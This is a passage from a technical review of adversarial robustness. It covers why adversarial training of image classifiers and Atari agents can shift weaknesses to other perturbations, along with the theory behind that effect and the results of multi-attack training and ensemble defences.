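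Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) that large budgets exaggerate this kind of transfer. An attack at 16 grey levels may damage the picture so much that many networks fail, whether or not they share a particular weakness. In their test at that budget, PGD attacks made on one defended network fooled undefended networks 78.5% of the time. They therefore prefer a budget of 4 grey levels and count only pictures that every network under comparison classified correctly before the attack.

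With these stricter rules, attacks made on one defended network and tried on another succeeded 5.8% of the time on average, across four networks of different designs. Direct attacks on the same networks succeeded between 14.2% and 42.0% of the time. Attacks made on an undefended ResNet-50, a standard image network, fooled its defended counterpart only 0.4% of the time. Attacks made on the defended version fooled the undefended one 5.6% of the time, close to the rates between defended networks. The defended networks therefore share weaknesses to a modest extent, but these results do not reproduce the large gap between defended and undefended targets that Awad and colleagues found.

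Wang and colleagues also compared the networks' gradients. They marked each pixel value +1 if increasing it would clearly raise the loss, −1 if increasing it would clearly lower the loss, and 0 if increasing it would have little effect. The resulting maps had almost nothing in common between two undefended networks, or between a defended and an undefended one. Maps from defended networks resembled each other, even when the networks had different designs. This supports the idea that defended networks share sensitivities, but like Korkmaz's directions, the maps show where a network is sensitive and little about how sensitive it is.

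Among the adversarially trained systems, those that answer questions about pictures had the smallest gap between the success rates of direct attacks and attacks made for another system. Wang and colleagues kept the language model fixed and changed only the image-processing part. Attacks transferred between two adversarially trained versions, FARE and SimCLIP, in 11.6% and 11.8% of cases. Direct attacks succeeded in 13.8% of cases on FARE and 12.8% on SimCLIP.

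Awad and colleagues explain the sharing by saying that defended networks rely on meaningful parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, while undefended ones rely on texture and patches of background. They base this on attribution maps for a few networks, and it is in tension with Moayeri and colleagues' finding that many defended networks rely more on backgrounds. Swapping the background tests that reliance directly, so it should count for more than a few attribution maps. The two studies also used different kinds of training, and Moayeri and colleagues found mixed effects for the ℓ∞ kind that Awad and colleagues used.

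### What the classifier results say about agents

The classifier studies show that adversarial training can make a weakness grow. The same could happen to Atari agents, because they also process images with neural networks and use defences with similar pixel budgets. It is harder to predict which weakness would grow. Krishnamachari and colleagues and Maiya and colleagues found that frequency patterns depend on the training images, and a game screen, with its small, sharp figures on a flat background, is very different from a photograph.

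In Korkmaz's sweep, a moderate increase in brightness ruined a defended agent's performance and barely affected an undefended agent. Defended classifiers, however, performed almost as well on brighter pictures, so the classifier results do not support Korkmaz's brightness result, although both concern low-frequency changes. One possible reason for the difference is that photographs are taken in many kinds of light, so a classifier learns during training that brightness rarely matters, while an Atari game always appears to the agent at the same brightness. If so, varying the brightness during an agent's training should remove the weakness.

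The background results suggest an easy experiment to run on agents. Korkmaz proposed, based on heat maps of Freeway, that defended agents respond to parts of the screen irrelevant to the task. One could replace those parts, leave the player, obstacles and score unchanged, and measure how many points each agent loses. Comparing matching and random backgrounds, as Moayeri and colleagues did, would separate the effect of a misleading background from the effect of editing the picture.

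The size of an effect on a classifier, such as a ten-point fall in accuracy, is a poor guide to how many points an agent would lose. A classifier's mistake on one picture does not affect the next, but an agent's mistake changes the situation it faces afterwards. One wrong move may do no harm if the agent can correct it, or it may end the game.

The defences also differ in that a classifier learns the correct label, whereas SA-DQN trains an agent to keep its own choice of action. This can distort the values the agent assigns to other actions, a side effect with no close counterpart in the classifier studies. The defence may therefore give an agent weaknesses that no experiment on classifiers would reveal.

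Attacks also seem to transfer differently to defended classifiers and defended agents. Wang and colleagues found that attacks made on an undefended classifier almost never fooled its defended counterpart, but defended agents lost much of their score when Korkmaz applied patterns from undefended agents. The tests are not equivalent, because those patterns may well have been larger than the perturbations used in the agents' training. Korkmaz took patterns only from undefended agents, and the classifier results suggest that patterns from another defended agent might do more damage. Testing this would require only a second defended agent trained from a different random start.

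## Why removing one sensitivity can create another

Classifiers trained against small pixel changes sometimes do worse in fog or depend more on backgrounds, and sometimes show no new weakness. Theory can help explain why the results differ. A network that stops using one feature must either predict less accurately or rely more on other features, which may be vulnerable to different changes. Three arguments develop this idea, each with its own assumptions about the data and the attacker. All three concern systems that predict a label or a number, not agents that act for a reward.

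### The information in non-robust features

The arguments matter only if non-robust features carry real information. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known evidence that they do in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can make that average negative.

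Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks can learn from such features alone. They picked a random target class for each training picture in CIFAR-10, altered the picture slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture labelled "cat" might therefore still look like a dog to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original pictures and 10% expected by chance.

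A harsher version of the experiment gave every class one fixed wrong target, so that all dogs were labelled as cats, for example. A network that learned the visible shapes would then call ordinary dogs cats. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was still 43.7%, so the faint patterns must have outweighed the misleading shapes in many cases. This answers the objection that the alterations might have added a little visible information about the target class.

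Ilyas and colleagues also analysed what adversarial training does to such features in a simple case. The two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means +μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which holds the features' variances and correlations. If the features are independent, the best classifier gives each one a weight of μ/σ², its mean divided by its variance. Training against an ℓ2 attacker keeps the means but replaces Σ with

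Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4)

where I is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as the attacker's budget grows. All the variances increase, and small ones increase by the largest factor. The classifier therefore treats a faint but precise feature as if it were noisy.

Suppose feature A has a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and feature B has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1. They are equally informative, and their standard weights are 10 and 1. An input with both features at their positive means scores 10 × 0.1 + 1 × 1 = 2. The answer flips when the score reaches zero, which takes a change of 0.2 in A or 2 in B. With λ = 4, the variances become 0.31 and 1.46, the weights become 0.33 and 0.69, and the score falls to 0.72. Flipping the answer now takes a change of 2.2 in A but only 1.05 in B.

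As intended, the defence raises the smallest ℓ2 change that flips this answer from 0.20 to 0.95. But a change of 1.5 in B alone flips the defended classifier's answer but not the undefended one's. In Korkmaz's brightness sweep, moderate shifts likewise ruined only the defended agent. The weight on B fell from 1 to 0.69, but the total score fell further because A no longer contributed much to it, so the answer became easier to flip through B. A weakness can therefore move without the network learning anything new.

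### Spreading the attacker's budget

Moayeri and colleagues derived their prediction about backgrounds from a model in which adversarial training makes a learner start using a new feature. The target Y is a sum of Gaussian features, weighted by θ\*, plus noise of variance σ_w². Spurious features correlate with the core features but don't themselves affect Y, so their true weights in θ\* are zero. A learner predicts Y with weights θ, and an attacker can change the features by any δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε.

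The attacker can move the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This second norm, the dual norm, is ℓ2 for an ℓ2 attacker, ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ attacker and ℓ∞ for an ℓ1 attacker. The worst perturbation pushes the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong, so it adds ε‖θ‖q to the size of the error. Without an attack, the error is Gaussian with variance

σ² = (θ − θ\*)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ\*) + σ_w²

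and its average absolute size is c₁σ, where c₁² = 2/π. Squaring the enlarged error and averaging gives σ² + 2c₁σε‖θ‖q + ε²‖θ‖q², which rearranges to Moayeri and colleagues' Theorem 1:

adversarial loss = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖q)², with c₂ = 1 − c₁²

Standard training minimises σ² alone and yields θ\*, which does not use the spurious features. Adversarial training also penalises large weights, and the attacker's norm determines how the penalty depends on the distribution of the weights.

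Suppose the target equals feature 1 plus noise of variance 0.01. Feature 2 is spurious but has a correlation of 0.9 with feature 1. Both features have variance 1, and ε is 0.5. The table compares a learner that uses only feature 1 with one that uses both.

| Weights | Clean error (σ²) | Loss, ℓ2 attacker | Loss, ℓ∞ attacker | Clean error if the correlation vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.010 |
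| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.028 | 0.275 | 0.412 | 0.190 |

Under the ℓ2 attacker, splitting the weight reduces its norm from 1 to 0.76, which more than makes up for the slightly worse predictions. The attacker has to spread its budget over two features and does less damage. Training could also reduce the loss by shrinking the weight on feature 1 and leaving feature 2 alone, but the loss would then fall no lower than about 0.32. There is some incentive to use feature 2 at any positive budget, because a very small weight on it adds almost nothing to the ℓ2 norm.

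The new weakness appears when the correlation vanishes, for example when a boat is on a trailer. The mean squared error then rises from 0.028 to 0.19 for the learner with split weights, but stays at 0.01 for the undefended learner. This is relocation in the strict sense, because the undefended learner had no sensitivity to feature 2.

An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full budget at once, so splitting the weight does not reduce the damage. The ℓ1 norm of the weights is 1 in both rows, so the less accurate learner has the higher loss. But the incentive to split the weight returns if the spurious feature has a large scale. If feature 2 has three times the scale, a weight of 0.1 contributes as much to the output as 0.3 did before, the ℓ1 norm falls to 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.295.

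Moayeri and colleagues found the same dependence in simulations with two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attackers, reliance on the spurious features rose with the budget. Under an ℓ∞ attacker, it rose only when they scaled those features up. The Atari defences mostly use ℓ∞ budgets, so for agents the theorem would predict a move from faint but genuine cues to bold but unreliable ones, but not from one bold cue to another.

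The proof assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, as an object and its background do, and that the learner has unlimited data. It does not explain the ℓ∞-trained classifiers that relied on backgrounds less than their undefended counterparts did.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) offer a possible reason in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They study a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature, and vary how often the spurious feature agrees with the label in training and how cleanly each feature separates the classes. They measure accuracy on balanced data, where the spurious feature doesn't help predict the label. If the spurious feature separates the classes better and nearly always agrees with the label, perturbing the training data lowers this accuracy under both norms they study. If it agrees only moderately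 often, ℓ∞ perturbations raise accuracy over a broad range of settings. They can also raise it when the spurious correlation is very strong, if the core feature separates the classes better.

To make the mathematics tractable, Wang and colleagues perturb the data once, against a fixed classifier, and train a second classifier on the result. Full adversarial training on artificial data gave a similar pattern. They did not test photographs, where there is no good way to measure how separable a background is. Still, their result means that even the direction of the effect depends on the training data, which is one reason to expect results to differ between Atari games.

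### Perturbations that no classifier can resist together

In Moayeri and colleagues' model, making a learner more robust increases its errors on shifted data. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove a more severe trade-off for an artificial task, in which any classifier that resists one kind of attack fails against another.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is Gaussian with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. Suppose p₀ = 0.95, d = 10,000 and α = 2. Then x₀ gives the right label 95% of the time. Each of the other features is nearly useless alone, because η is only 0.02, but their sum has mean 200y and standard deviation 100, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

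An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.04 can shift the mean of every weak feature from +0.02 to −0.02, which moves the mean of the sum from 200 to −200. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this ability to shift many weak features at once as the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples exist. The same attacker can change x₀ by at most 0.04. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip x₀ from +1 to −1 but can move the sum by at most 2.

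In Theorem 1, Tramèr and Boneh show that any classifier's error rate, averaged over these two attackers, is at least one half, so no classifier does better on average than one that always answers +1. They call such attacks mutually exclusive perturbations.

The proof compares two attacked inputs. In the first, the label is +1 and the ℓ∞ attacker has shifted the weak features to the distribution for −1, while x₀ keeps the distribution for +1. In the second, the label is −1 and the ℓ1 attacker has flipped x₀ to the distribution for +1, while the weak features keep the one for −1. The two inputs therefore have identical distributions, so a classifier must answer +1 equally often on both, which is correct only in the first case. The same holds with the signs reversed, so the accuracies against these two perturbations add up to exactly 1, and better attacks can only reduce the total.

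A classifier that relies on the sum therefore resists the ℓ1 attacker and fails against the ℓ∞ attacker. If ℓ∞ training makes it rely on x₀ instead, its accuracy is 95% against the ℓ∞ attacker but at most 5% against the ℓ1 attacker.

A second theorem extends the conflict to rotations and small shifts, which are more relevant to the Atari tests. The features form a grid, and the attacker can move x₀ to any of N positions, where N is 49 for shifts of up to three pixels in each direction. A classifier can ignore those positions and use the remaining weak features, but then an ℓ∞ attacker defeats it. If it relies on x₀, the spatial attacker can hide x₀ among the weak features. The average error is at least one half minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

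Neither theorem requires relocation in real networks, because an undefended network may have no robustness to lose. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests on CIFAR-10, the undefended network had 0% accuracy against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. After training on ℓ∞ attacks, it had 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and 16.4% against ℓ1 attacks, so its weakness to ℓ1 attacks shrank slightly even though it hadn't trained on them. Networks trained on both attacks also did far better than the theorem would allow if photographs had the structure of the artificial task. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that ℓ∞-trained networks were weakest against ℓ1 attacks, but a coverage gap would produce the same result.

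Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, consider how any differentiable network behaves near a single picture, without using the artificial data. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For very small budgets, the harm an ℓp attacker can do is proportional to the dual norm of g, and the harm from colour changes depends only on the part of g along the colour directions. They assume that the network must keep a slope of at least C along some direction u that matters for the task, and that u lies partly, but not wholly, along the colour directions.

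In two dimensions, let the first axis be a colour change, and let u = (0.6, 0.8) and C = 1. The shortest gradient that meets the requirement is u itself, which has length 1 and leaves the network with a slope of 0.6 along the colour axis. If the network must be insensitive to colour, the gradient's first component must be zero, and the shortest gradient is then (0, 1.25). This makes the network 25% more sensitive to the worst small pixel change.

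Whether training moves the weakness depends on the network's initial gradient. If the gradient is (0, 1.25) and training against pixel changes brings it to (0.6, 0.8), the network's greatest sensitivity falls from 1.25 to 1, but its sensitivity to colour rises from 0 to 0.6. If the gradient starts at (3, 2) and training brings it to the same point, both sensitivities fall. The theorem compares only the best achievable gradients, and an ordinary network may be far from them. An undefended agent that keeps playing on a brighter screen, as Korkmaz's did, already tolerates that change, and training could make it less tolerant.

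Some evidence suggests that such conflicts are common in practice. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports briefly fine-tuning an ℓ∞-defended CIFAR-10 network against one attack at a time and measuring its accuracy against all of them. The gains and losses added up to −0.355.

### Ignoring changes that matter

A defence can also harm a system by making it too insensitive. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the familiar kind of adversarial example, where a change to the input alters the system's answer but not the right answer, from invariance-based examples, where the right answer changes and the system keeps its old one. Suppose the smallest change that turns a picture into a genuine example of another class has size ε\*. A network that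 keeps its correct answer to the original picture under every change up to some size greater than ε\* must get the new picture wrong.

Choosing a smaller radius does not fully solve the problem, because ℓp norms match human judgement poorly. A faint pattern over the whole picture can have a larger ℓ2 norm than a few strokes that turn a 3 into a 5. A radius small enough to exclude the strokes may leave the network vulnerable to the pattern. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance without this defect is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had such a distance could classify every input by its nearest labelled neighbour.

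Researchers tested the argument on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits, a program searched for the closest training image of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and changed the original to look more like it, by at most 0.4 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand within the same kind of limit. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the digits altered by the program and 88% of those altered by hand.

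One network's developers had proved that it classifies at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It agreed with people on 60% of the automated examples (63% by the figure in the paper's results section) and on 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof was correct, because the network did keep its original answers, but those answers were wrong where the changes had turned one digit into another.

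Tramèr and colleagues also tested an undefended network, so some of these errors can be attributed to the defence. On automated examples where people had changed their answer, the undefended network gave the new answer 33% of the time at a limit of 0.3 and 51% at 0.4. A network trained with PGD at 0.3 gave it 0% and 16% of the time. Each percentage is based on a few dozen examples at most, but other defended networks also did worse than the undefended one. Even training with a radius below 0.1 made the problem worse. Rotating and shifting the training digits reduced it, but networks trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

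These networks err by responding too little, so their errors are not relocation as defined here, which requires a sensitivity to rise. But they must still base their answers on some feature. Tramèr and colleagues describe a task in which a feature x₁ = ±½ determines the right answer and another feature, x₂ = ±1, agrees with it in nearly all the training data. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.99 can reverse the sign of x₁ but not x₂, so training against that attacker favours a classifier that uses only x₂. This matches Moayeri and colleagues' ℓ∞ case, in which the spurious feature has a larger scale than the core one. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be such a feature, because it helps to identify an 8 in that dataset and survives changes of 0.4.

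This danger is probably small at the usual budget for Atari agents, which is 1/255, or one grey level. When the ball in Pong moves by one pixel, the pixels at its edge change by the full contrast between the ball and the background, which is far larger. Training at this budget therefore does not require the agent to ignore that movement. The danger grows with the budget and would be greatest in games where a faint mark on the screen determines the right move.

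### Proofs that training removes a weakness

Li and Li (2024) reach a more favourable theoretical conclusion in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*. They analyse a two-layer network that learns from pictures made of patches. A few patches contain a strong feature of the picture's class, and many contain a weak one. They prove that standard training mainly teaches the network the weak features because there are so many of them, and that adversarial training suppresses the weak features and strengthens the strong ones.

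This result is compatible with adversarial training moving a weakness instead of removing it. In Li and Li's data, the strong feature always indicates the right class both during and after training, so relying on it more does no harm. But the set-up doesn't specify what the feature depicts. If the strong patches showed the water around a boat, the same training would make the network depend more on water.

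*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) reports a small experiment with a similar result. A network had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Thirty features had values of up to 6, and the other seventy up to 0.2. The experiment tested four settings for how often features were active. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the seventy features with small values at all four settings, while standard training dropped none at two of them.

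Elimadi's experiment supports the idea that adversarial training discards non-robust features, but it could hardly have shown one feature replacing another. The features were independent and the network had to reconstruct each one separately, so none could substitute for another. The attacker's budget was also several times the largest value a faint feature could take. In the models where a weakness moves, by contrast, several features help predict the same answer, so the learner can rely on one when using another adds too much to its loss.

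### From labels to long-run reward

No theorem shows that relocation must occur in agents, and one result suggests it need not. Li and colleagues consider only perturbations that leave the best action unchanged, and prove that under this condition the policy that is best without an attack is also best under attack. If the best action is the same for the altered picture as for the true state, an agent that always takes the best action for the picture it sees will still act correctly. The argument does not depend on the kind of alteration, so a single ideal policy could withstand pixel noise, rotation and brighter screens together.

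This does not contradict Tramèr and Boneh, because their artificial task violates the condition. After an attack, an input with the label +1 can look exactly like an attacked input with the label −1, so no classifier can tell them apart. Many of the Atari alterations leave the information in place, as DMBP's wins at Pong showed, so at least in that game a weakness to them is avoidable.

Training may fail to find an ideal policy even when one exists. Li and colleagues argue that ordinary training aims at the right policy but measures error in the wrong way. It reduces the average error in the Q-values, but robustness requires limiting the largest error, because an attacker will look for the state where the agent is most wrong. A network with a small average error can therefore still be fragile, and training that corrects the error in one region of inputs may increase it in another.

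Moayeri and colleagues' argument also needs some care when applied to agents. Their loss penalizes every unit of weight, however safe the prediction, whereas the SA-DQN penalty has no further effect once the preferred action scores higher than every other action by a fixed margin in every allowed perturbed picture. The SA-DQN penalty therefore pushes an agent to spread its reliance over other cues only where its main cue doesn't already secure that margin.

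An agent's training data also depend on its behaviour. A classifier sees the same photographs whatever it answers, so a background that matches the label in 95% of them will keep matching at that rate. If a game-playing agent relies on an unreliable cue, its mistakes can take it into situations where the cue fails, and it then loses reward and learns to rely on the cue less. But an agent that plays well may visit so few kinds of situations that a spurious cue never fails during training.

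Zhang and colleagues prove that, without the condition that the best action stays the same, an agent facing the strongest attacker may have no optimal policy among those that use only the current observation. They suggest studying policies that also use past observations. Such policies could avoid some of the conflicts that Tramèr and Boneh describe, because two situations that look identical in a single altered frame may differ in earlier frames.

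## Training against many kinds of perturbation at once

If adversarial training moves weaknesses to the perturbations it left out, the obvious remedy is to train against more kinds. Researchers have tried this with two perturbation families, with twenty-one, and with varied image changes that involve no attacker. Wider training protects a network against more families, but usually with somewhat less robustness to each, and the protection often doesn't extend far beyond the perturbations used in training.

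### Worst-case and average training

With perturbation families S₁, …, Sₙ, the inner step of adversarial training runs one attack per family on every picture. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of using the results. Worst-case training uses only the version of the picture with the highest loss:

min over θ of E [ max over i of max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Average training uses all of them:

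min over θ of E [ (1/n) Σ over i of max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

If the worst pixel change raises the loss on a picture to 2.0 and the worst rotation raises it to 0.5, worst-case training uses only the pixel change, while average training uses both and averages their losses to 1.25. With n kinds of perturbation, both schemes require n times as many attacks as ordinary adversarial training.

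Average accuracy is the network's mean accuracy across the attacks, while union accuracy is the share of pictures it classifies correctly under every attack. If a network withstands only rotation on half the pictures and only pixel changes on the other half, its average accuracy is 50% and its union accuracy is zero. Union accuracy is the better measure when an attacker can choose the attack.

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh paired ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 with either ℓ1 changes or spatial changes (rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels). The table gives union accuracy for each pair. The last row is the highest union accuracy one network could reach if it matched each specialised network on the attack that network was trained against.

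| Trained on | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | ℓ∞ and spatial |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other family only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both, average | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Both, worst case | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Limit without a trade-off | 66.2% | 71.0% |

Training on both families of perturbation clearly beats training on one, but falls about five percentage points short of the limit. Across their experiments, Tramèr and Boneh usually found 5 to 10 percentage points of extra error. The two schemes' results are too close to rank them on 1,000 test pictures.

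Some of this drop in accuracy may come from the training method rather than a true conflict between the families. The jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data, so they fell short only on new pictures. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised examples because they could not find features robust to both attacks. Yet rotating a CIFAR-10 picture leaves black areas at its edges, and a system could check for these and pass the picture to the appropriate specialised network. That system would average about 77% accuracy on the second pair, compared with 73.0% for the network with average training.

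### A failure on handwritten digits

The result was much worse on MNIST digits. Separate networks can resist ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks there, but a network trained on all three had a union accuracy of only about 50%, partly because of gradient masking.

Most pixels in an MNIST picture are black, with a value of 0. A network trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 learns to ignore any pixel below roughly that value, which defeats the ℓ∞ attack. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 10 can turn ten black pixels fully white, which takes them past the threshold. But the network's output does not change while a pixel stays below the threshold, so the gradient there is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Attacks that try changes and observe the output, without using gradients, do find the weakness.

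Training can even favour gradient masking. The network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks had a lower loss against gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than the networks trained on those attacks, although it was far less robust to them. Athalye and colleagues had judged that PGD-based adversarial training does not rely on masking. On MNIST that seemed to hold for networks trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks alone, but the networks trained on all three norms masked their gradients for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Anyone who trains an agent on several kinds of perturbation should therefore also test it with attacks that do not use gradients.

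### Varied image changes and the fog result

Training can cover many kinds of perturbation without an attacker. AutoAugment uses an automated search to choose a mixture of image transformations for accuracy on clean pictures, then trains a network on pictures altered by them. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast changes, because both appear in CIFAR-10-C, and tested the resulting network on that benchmark's 15 kinds of damage. It beat standard training on all of them except coarse pixelation. Average accuracy on the benchmark rose from 77.3% to 86.1%, and accuracy on clean pictures rose from 96.3% to 96.9%. But Yin and colleagues also found that the AutoAugment network was more sensitive at some frequencies than the network with standard training.

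In an appendix, they tested more directly whether training on many kinds of damage protects against a new kind. For each of 13 kinds, they trained a network on all the others and tested it on the one left out. The trained network was more accurate than the undefended one in 12 of the 13 cases. The gain was large when training included a similar kind of damage. Accuracy under Gaussian blur, for example, rose from 72.7% to 94.5% after training that included other blurs. Accuracy rose by only 0.6 points under fog and fell by 0.9 points under brightness changes, though the undefended network already handled both well and had less room to improve.

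In another experiment, Yin and colleagues found that training a network on noise modelled on fog made it worse at recognising pictures in fog. They measured how much fog changes each frequency, on average, and trained the network on random noise with the same profile. This low-frequency noise should have helped if sensitivity to low frequencies is what makes fog harmful. The network did become more robust to low-frequency waves, but at the highest fog severity its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the undefended network. A general loss of accuracy cannot explain the whole drop, because from the mildest fog to the thickest, the undefended network kept 77% of its accuracy and the noise-trained one kept 51%.

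This limits how far frequency can explain why weaknesses move, because two changes with the same frequency profile can affect a network in opposite ways. The profile records how strong each wave is, but not how the waves line up with one another or with the picture. Fog reduces the contrast between an object and its surroundings, whereas the artificial noise adds unrelated light and dark patches. Yin and colleagues add that natural pictures carry most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad shapes.

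Training on a change that alters the picture much as fog does can help a network handle fog. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, fine-tuned a network on pictures with altered contrast, and it became better at handling fog, frost and brightness without losing accuracy on unaltered pictures. Adding actual brightness or contrast changes to an agent's training is therefore safer than adding noise of a similar frequency.

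### Choosing which attack to train on

Running every attack at every training step becomes slow when there are many attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* describes a method that picks one of 21 attacks at each step. Three are the usual ℓp attacks. The other 18, labeled semantic in the paper, mostly make larger, structured changes, such as adding snow or a wood-grain pattern.

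The researchers ran their preliminary fine-tuning test with eleven of these attacks, one after another. Training on Gabor, a striped noise, raised accuracy across the eleven attacks by an average of 6.5 points, and training on ℓ1 raised it by 5.3. Training on JPEG compression lowered it by 9.0 points, and training on Wood lowered it by 10.8. The 121 changes in the full matrix total −1.58, an average loss of 1.3 points, compared with a total of −0.355 in the main text.

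Training on ℓ∞ attacks raised accuracy under ℓ2 attacks by 7.7 points, but training on ℓ2 attacks lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by 10.5 points. Each stage started from the network that the previous stage had produced, so a drop in accuracy may partly reverse a recent gain. The matrix is a rough guide to which attacks conflict, and training in a different order might change it.

The method chooses attacks during training by treating the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must work out which of several slot machines pays best while still playing them. An attack earns a reward if the loss under it has been falling, and a further reward if losses under other attacks fell while training used it. Each attack also gets a bonus of √(2 ln N / Nᵥ), where N is the number of steps so far and Nᵥ is the number that used attack v, so rarely used attacks get a larger bonus. After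 1,000 steps, an attack used ten times has a bonus of 1.18 and one used a hundred times has a bonus of 0.37. The method is more likely to choose attacks with higher scores for the next step.

On CIFAR-10, the weighted average accuracy over the 21 attacks rose from 33.5% for the ℓ∞-defended network to 51.8% with the bandit. Choosing attacks at random achieved 51.4%, so nearly all the gain came from training against many attacks. The bandit helped more on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, where it reached 57.8%, compared with 55.9% for random choice. A method that computes all 21 attacks at every step did slightly better on CIFAR-10, at 52.1%, but took about twenty times as long.

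### Specialists inside one system

A system can combine several specialist networks instead of relying on one network to resist every perturbation. Saikia and colleagues trained one network to handle high-frequency damage and another, the contrast-trained one, to handle low-frequency damage, then averaged their predictions. On damaged pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, the specialists had error rates of 31.5% and 39.1% separately, and averaging their predictions lowered this to 25.9%. Two networks each trained on all the changes had a combined error rate of 29.0%. On undamaged pictures, the specialist pair's error rate was 11.7%, compared with 11.8% for a single network without the specialist training.

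An attacker makes this harder. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, built a system with four specialists, one each for clean pictures and for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. To obtain them, they trained two networks, with weights θ₁ and θ₂, against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, and joined them by a curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)² θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) ω + t² θ₂

Each value of t between 0 and 1 gives a complete network on the curve, and training adjusts ω so that these networks resist perturbations in all three norms. The specialists come from different points on the curve. They share most of their layers, and at three layers a small router selects one specialist for each input.

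On CIFAR-100, the system had a clean accuracy of 58.3% and a union accuracy over the three norms of 18.2%, against 15.9% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On 100 ImageNet classes, its clean accuracy was 73.6% and its union accuracy 39.7%. For CIFAR-10, *S2O* (2026) reports state-of-the-art union accuracy from adding a penalty based on the network's weight statistics to an existing multi-norm method.

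The router, however, gives an attacker something new to exploit. Zhang and Wang designed an ℓ∞ attack that steers the router to the ℓ1 specialist and makes that specialist fail. They also varied how far a specialist's accuracy on its worst norm could fall below that of the best network on the curve. On ImageNet, relaxing this limit from 2 points to 10 raised accuracy under the ordinary ℓ∞ attack from 42.0% to 47.5%, but lowered it under the router attack, also ℓ∞, from 38.2% to 15.7%.

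Even with the strict limit, the router attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 14.6%. If the attack stayed within the standard ℓ∞ budget, the true union accuracy is at most 14.6%, and the system's lead over the earlier method may come from the choice of attack.

### Wider training for agents

In principle, the same approach carries over to agents. The SA-DQN penalty takes its maximum over a set B(s) of perturbed frames, which could include brighter or rotated ones. A brightness shift is a single number, so training could try several values, which would also avoid the masking seen on MNIST. Wang and Liu's agents handled rearranged kitchens better after training in them, and the image model that Sun and colleagues fine-tuned on rotated frames handled rotation better. However, these results don't show what happened to the agents' other weaknesses.

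In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) combined defences for a DQN agent in a motorway simulator. Their ensemble places three filters in front of one undefended agent. The first adds random noise to the observation, the second reconstructs the observation with a network trained on normal driving, and the third keeps only the observation's main patterns of variation. The agent acts on the average of the three results.

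Without an attack, the agent's average reward was 30.6. A one-step gradient attack reduced it to 5.9. No single filter raised it above 7.2, but the three together raised it to 18.4 and cut the collision rate under attack from 0.50 to 0.09. The attack used only the agent's gradient and ignored the filters. Filters also looked best under that condition in the *ARB4WM* benchmark. Mohan and colleagues give no score for the combined filters without an attack, so any loss of reward in normal driving is unknown.

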